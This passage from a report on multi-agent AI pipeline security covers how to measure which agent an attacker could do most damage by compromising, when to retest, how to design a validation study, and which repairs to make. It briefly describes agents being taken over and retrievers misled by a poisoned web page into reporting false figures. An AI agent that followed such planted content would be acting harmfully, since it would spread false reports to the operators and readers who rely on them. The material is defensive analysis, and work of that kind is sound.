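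Rare harms take more runs to measure. If 100 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be about 3%. Pilditch's tool therefore treats its interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%.

### When to measure again

A pipeline that handles several types of task may need a separate ranking of agents for each type, because different tasks use different agents and tools, but a small subset of tasks isn't enough to produce one. Lu and colleagues scored agents on 100 WorkBench tasks, of which 30 involved more than one kind of office work. With one paired run per task, 30 tasks can reliably detect only changes of about 26 points or more.

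The ranking can also go out of date when the operator changes nothing. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updated its model. The operator should repeat the measurement after any change of model, prompt, tool, permission or routing. Rewriting W's instructions can change R1's damage, so the new tests should cover the changed agent and every agent whose messages reach it.

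An operator can use a cheaper check to decide when to retest. Bhardwaj summarizes each run as a short list of numbers describing its behavior, such as its use of tools, and looks for shifts in those numbers. In experiments, this method had an 86% chance of detecting a change that pass-or-fail results missed entirely. A shift in behavior is a good reason to retest, though it doesn't prove that the ranking has changed.

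Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation towards real use, and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. For a pipeline that pays invoices, the stage after the sandbox could be a pilot with low payment limits.

### The comparison that is still missing

Operators could skip much of this work if an easily computed measure reliably predicted damage, but a single six-agent pipeline has too few agents to show whether any does. For example, a correlation of 0.7 across six agents would have an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.26 to 0.96.

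A convincing study would average over many pipelines, for example 40 six-agent pipelines split evenly among chains, stars, complete networks and hybrids. If the gap between two measures' correlations with damage had a standard deviation of 0.45 across pipelines, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.2. The pipelines should include checkers and final editors.

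The researchers would split each pipeline's tasks in half. On the first half, they would use clean or mildly altered runs to compute centrality, CAIR, Shapley values and the effects of deletion and small errors. On the second half, they would compromise each agent in turn, preparing every attack the same way, as Li and colleagues did in their simulated teams.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how to report such results. It gives rank correlations, the overlap between two methods' top ten agents, and the score of a random choice, although the first two measure agreement with Shapley values, not with damage. For six-agent pipelines, the natural equivalent of the overlap is the hit rate, the share of pipelines in which a measure's top agent is also the most damaging one. A random choice would score 17%. A measure with 24 hits in 40 pipelines would score 60%, with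 an interval from 45% to 74%, which is clearly better than chance but not clearly better than another measure's 50%. Because a near miss can be almost as useful as a hit, the study should also report the damage the measure's top agent could do as a share of the damage the most damaging agent could do.

A tougher baseline than random choice is to rank the agents by their job titles and permissions, without running anything. That ranking might put the final agent first and the orchestrator second. If CAIR or the Shapley value isn't more accurate than this ranking, operators have little reason to use it.

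Noise limits how high a measured correlation can be. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) estimated Shapley rankings of 15 pieces of data from 20 random orders, and the rankings from the two halves of those orders correlated at only 0.73. If a measure and the damage test each correlate at 0.8 with their own repeats, the measured correlation between them would be about 0.8 even if their underlying relationship were perfect. The study should therefore report those repeat correlations. It should also compute confidence intervals by resampling whole pipelines, because agents in the same pipeline affect one another's results.

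Such a study would be large but feasible. It would take about 5,500 runs per pipeline, or 220,000 in all, to test clean runs, deletion, small errors and compromise with 196 runs per condition, and the coalitions for Shapley values with 28 runs each. CAIR would add some more. Counted the same way, the model replacements that Lu and colleagues tested took about 170,000 runs.

### Acting on the ranking

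A damage score measures how much harm an attacker could do by taking over an agent, but not how likely a takeover is. If the retrievers read the open web and C reads only W's text, an operator might put the yearly chance of compromise at 10% for each retriever and 1% for C. Multiplying these chances by the damage scores gives an expected yearly harm of 0.05 for each retriever and 0.01 for C, so the retrievers deserve attention first even though C can do twice the damage.

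An operator can use the ranking to guide three kinds of repair, illustrated here with the reporting pipeline. Removing authority, such as C's power to rewrite reports, is often the easiest. Duplication works well for the retrievers, because adding a third lets W reject a single false figure by majority vote. The table shows the damage, counted in false reports, as the operator makes these changes in turn.

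| Pipeline | Each retriever | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C can only publish or withhold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third retriever added, W follows the majority | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

W started as the least dangerous agent and is now the most dangerous, so a check belongs right after it. This could be a fixed rule that compares the report's figure with the retrievers' figures. Because each repair changes the ranking, the operator should measure again before choosing the next repair.

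The third retriever helps only if it fails independently of the others. If all three read the same poisoned page, they will report the same false claim and W will follow it. A test that compromises one retriever at a time won't reveal this problem. W and C together can still publish anything, so they shouldn't share a model or a password.

The operator needs a different list to protect against outages. Silencing W or C stops every report, so a spare writer and a spare checker would help. The spare checker needs the same limits as C, or it would restore the power the operator has just removed.
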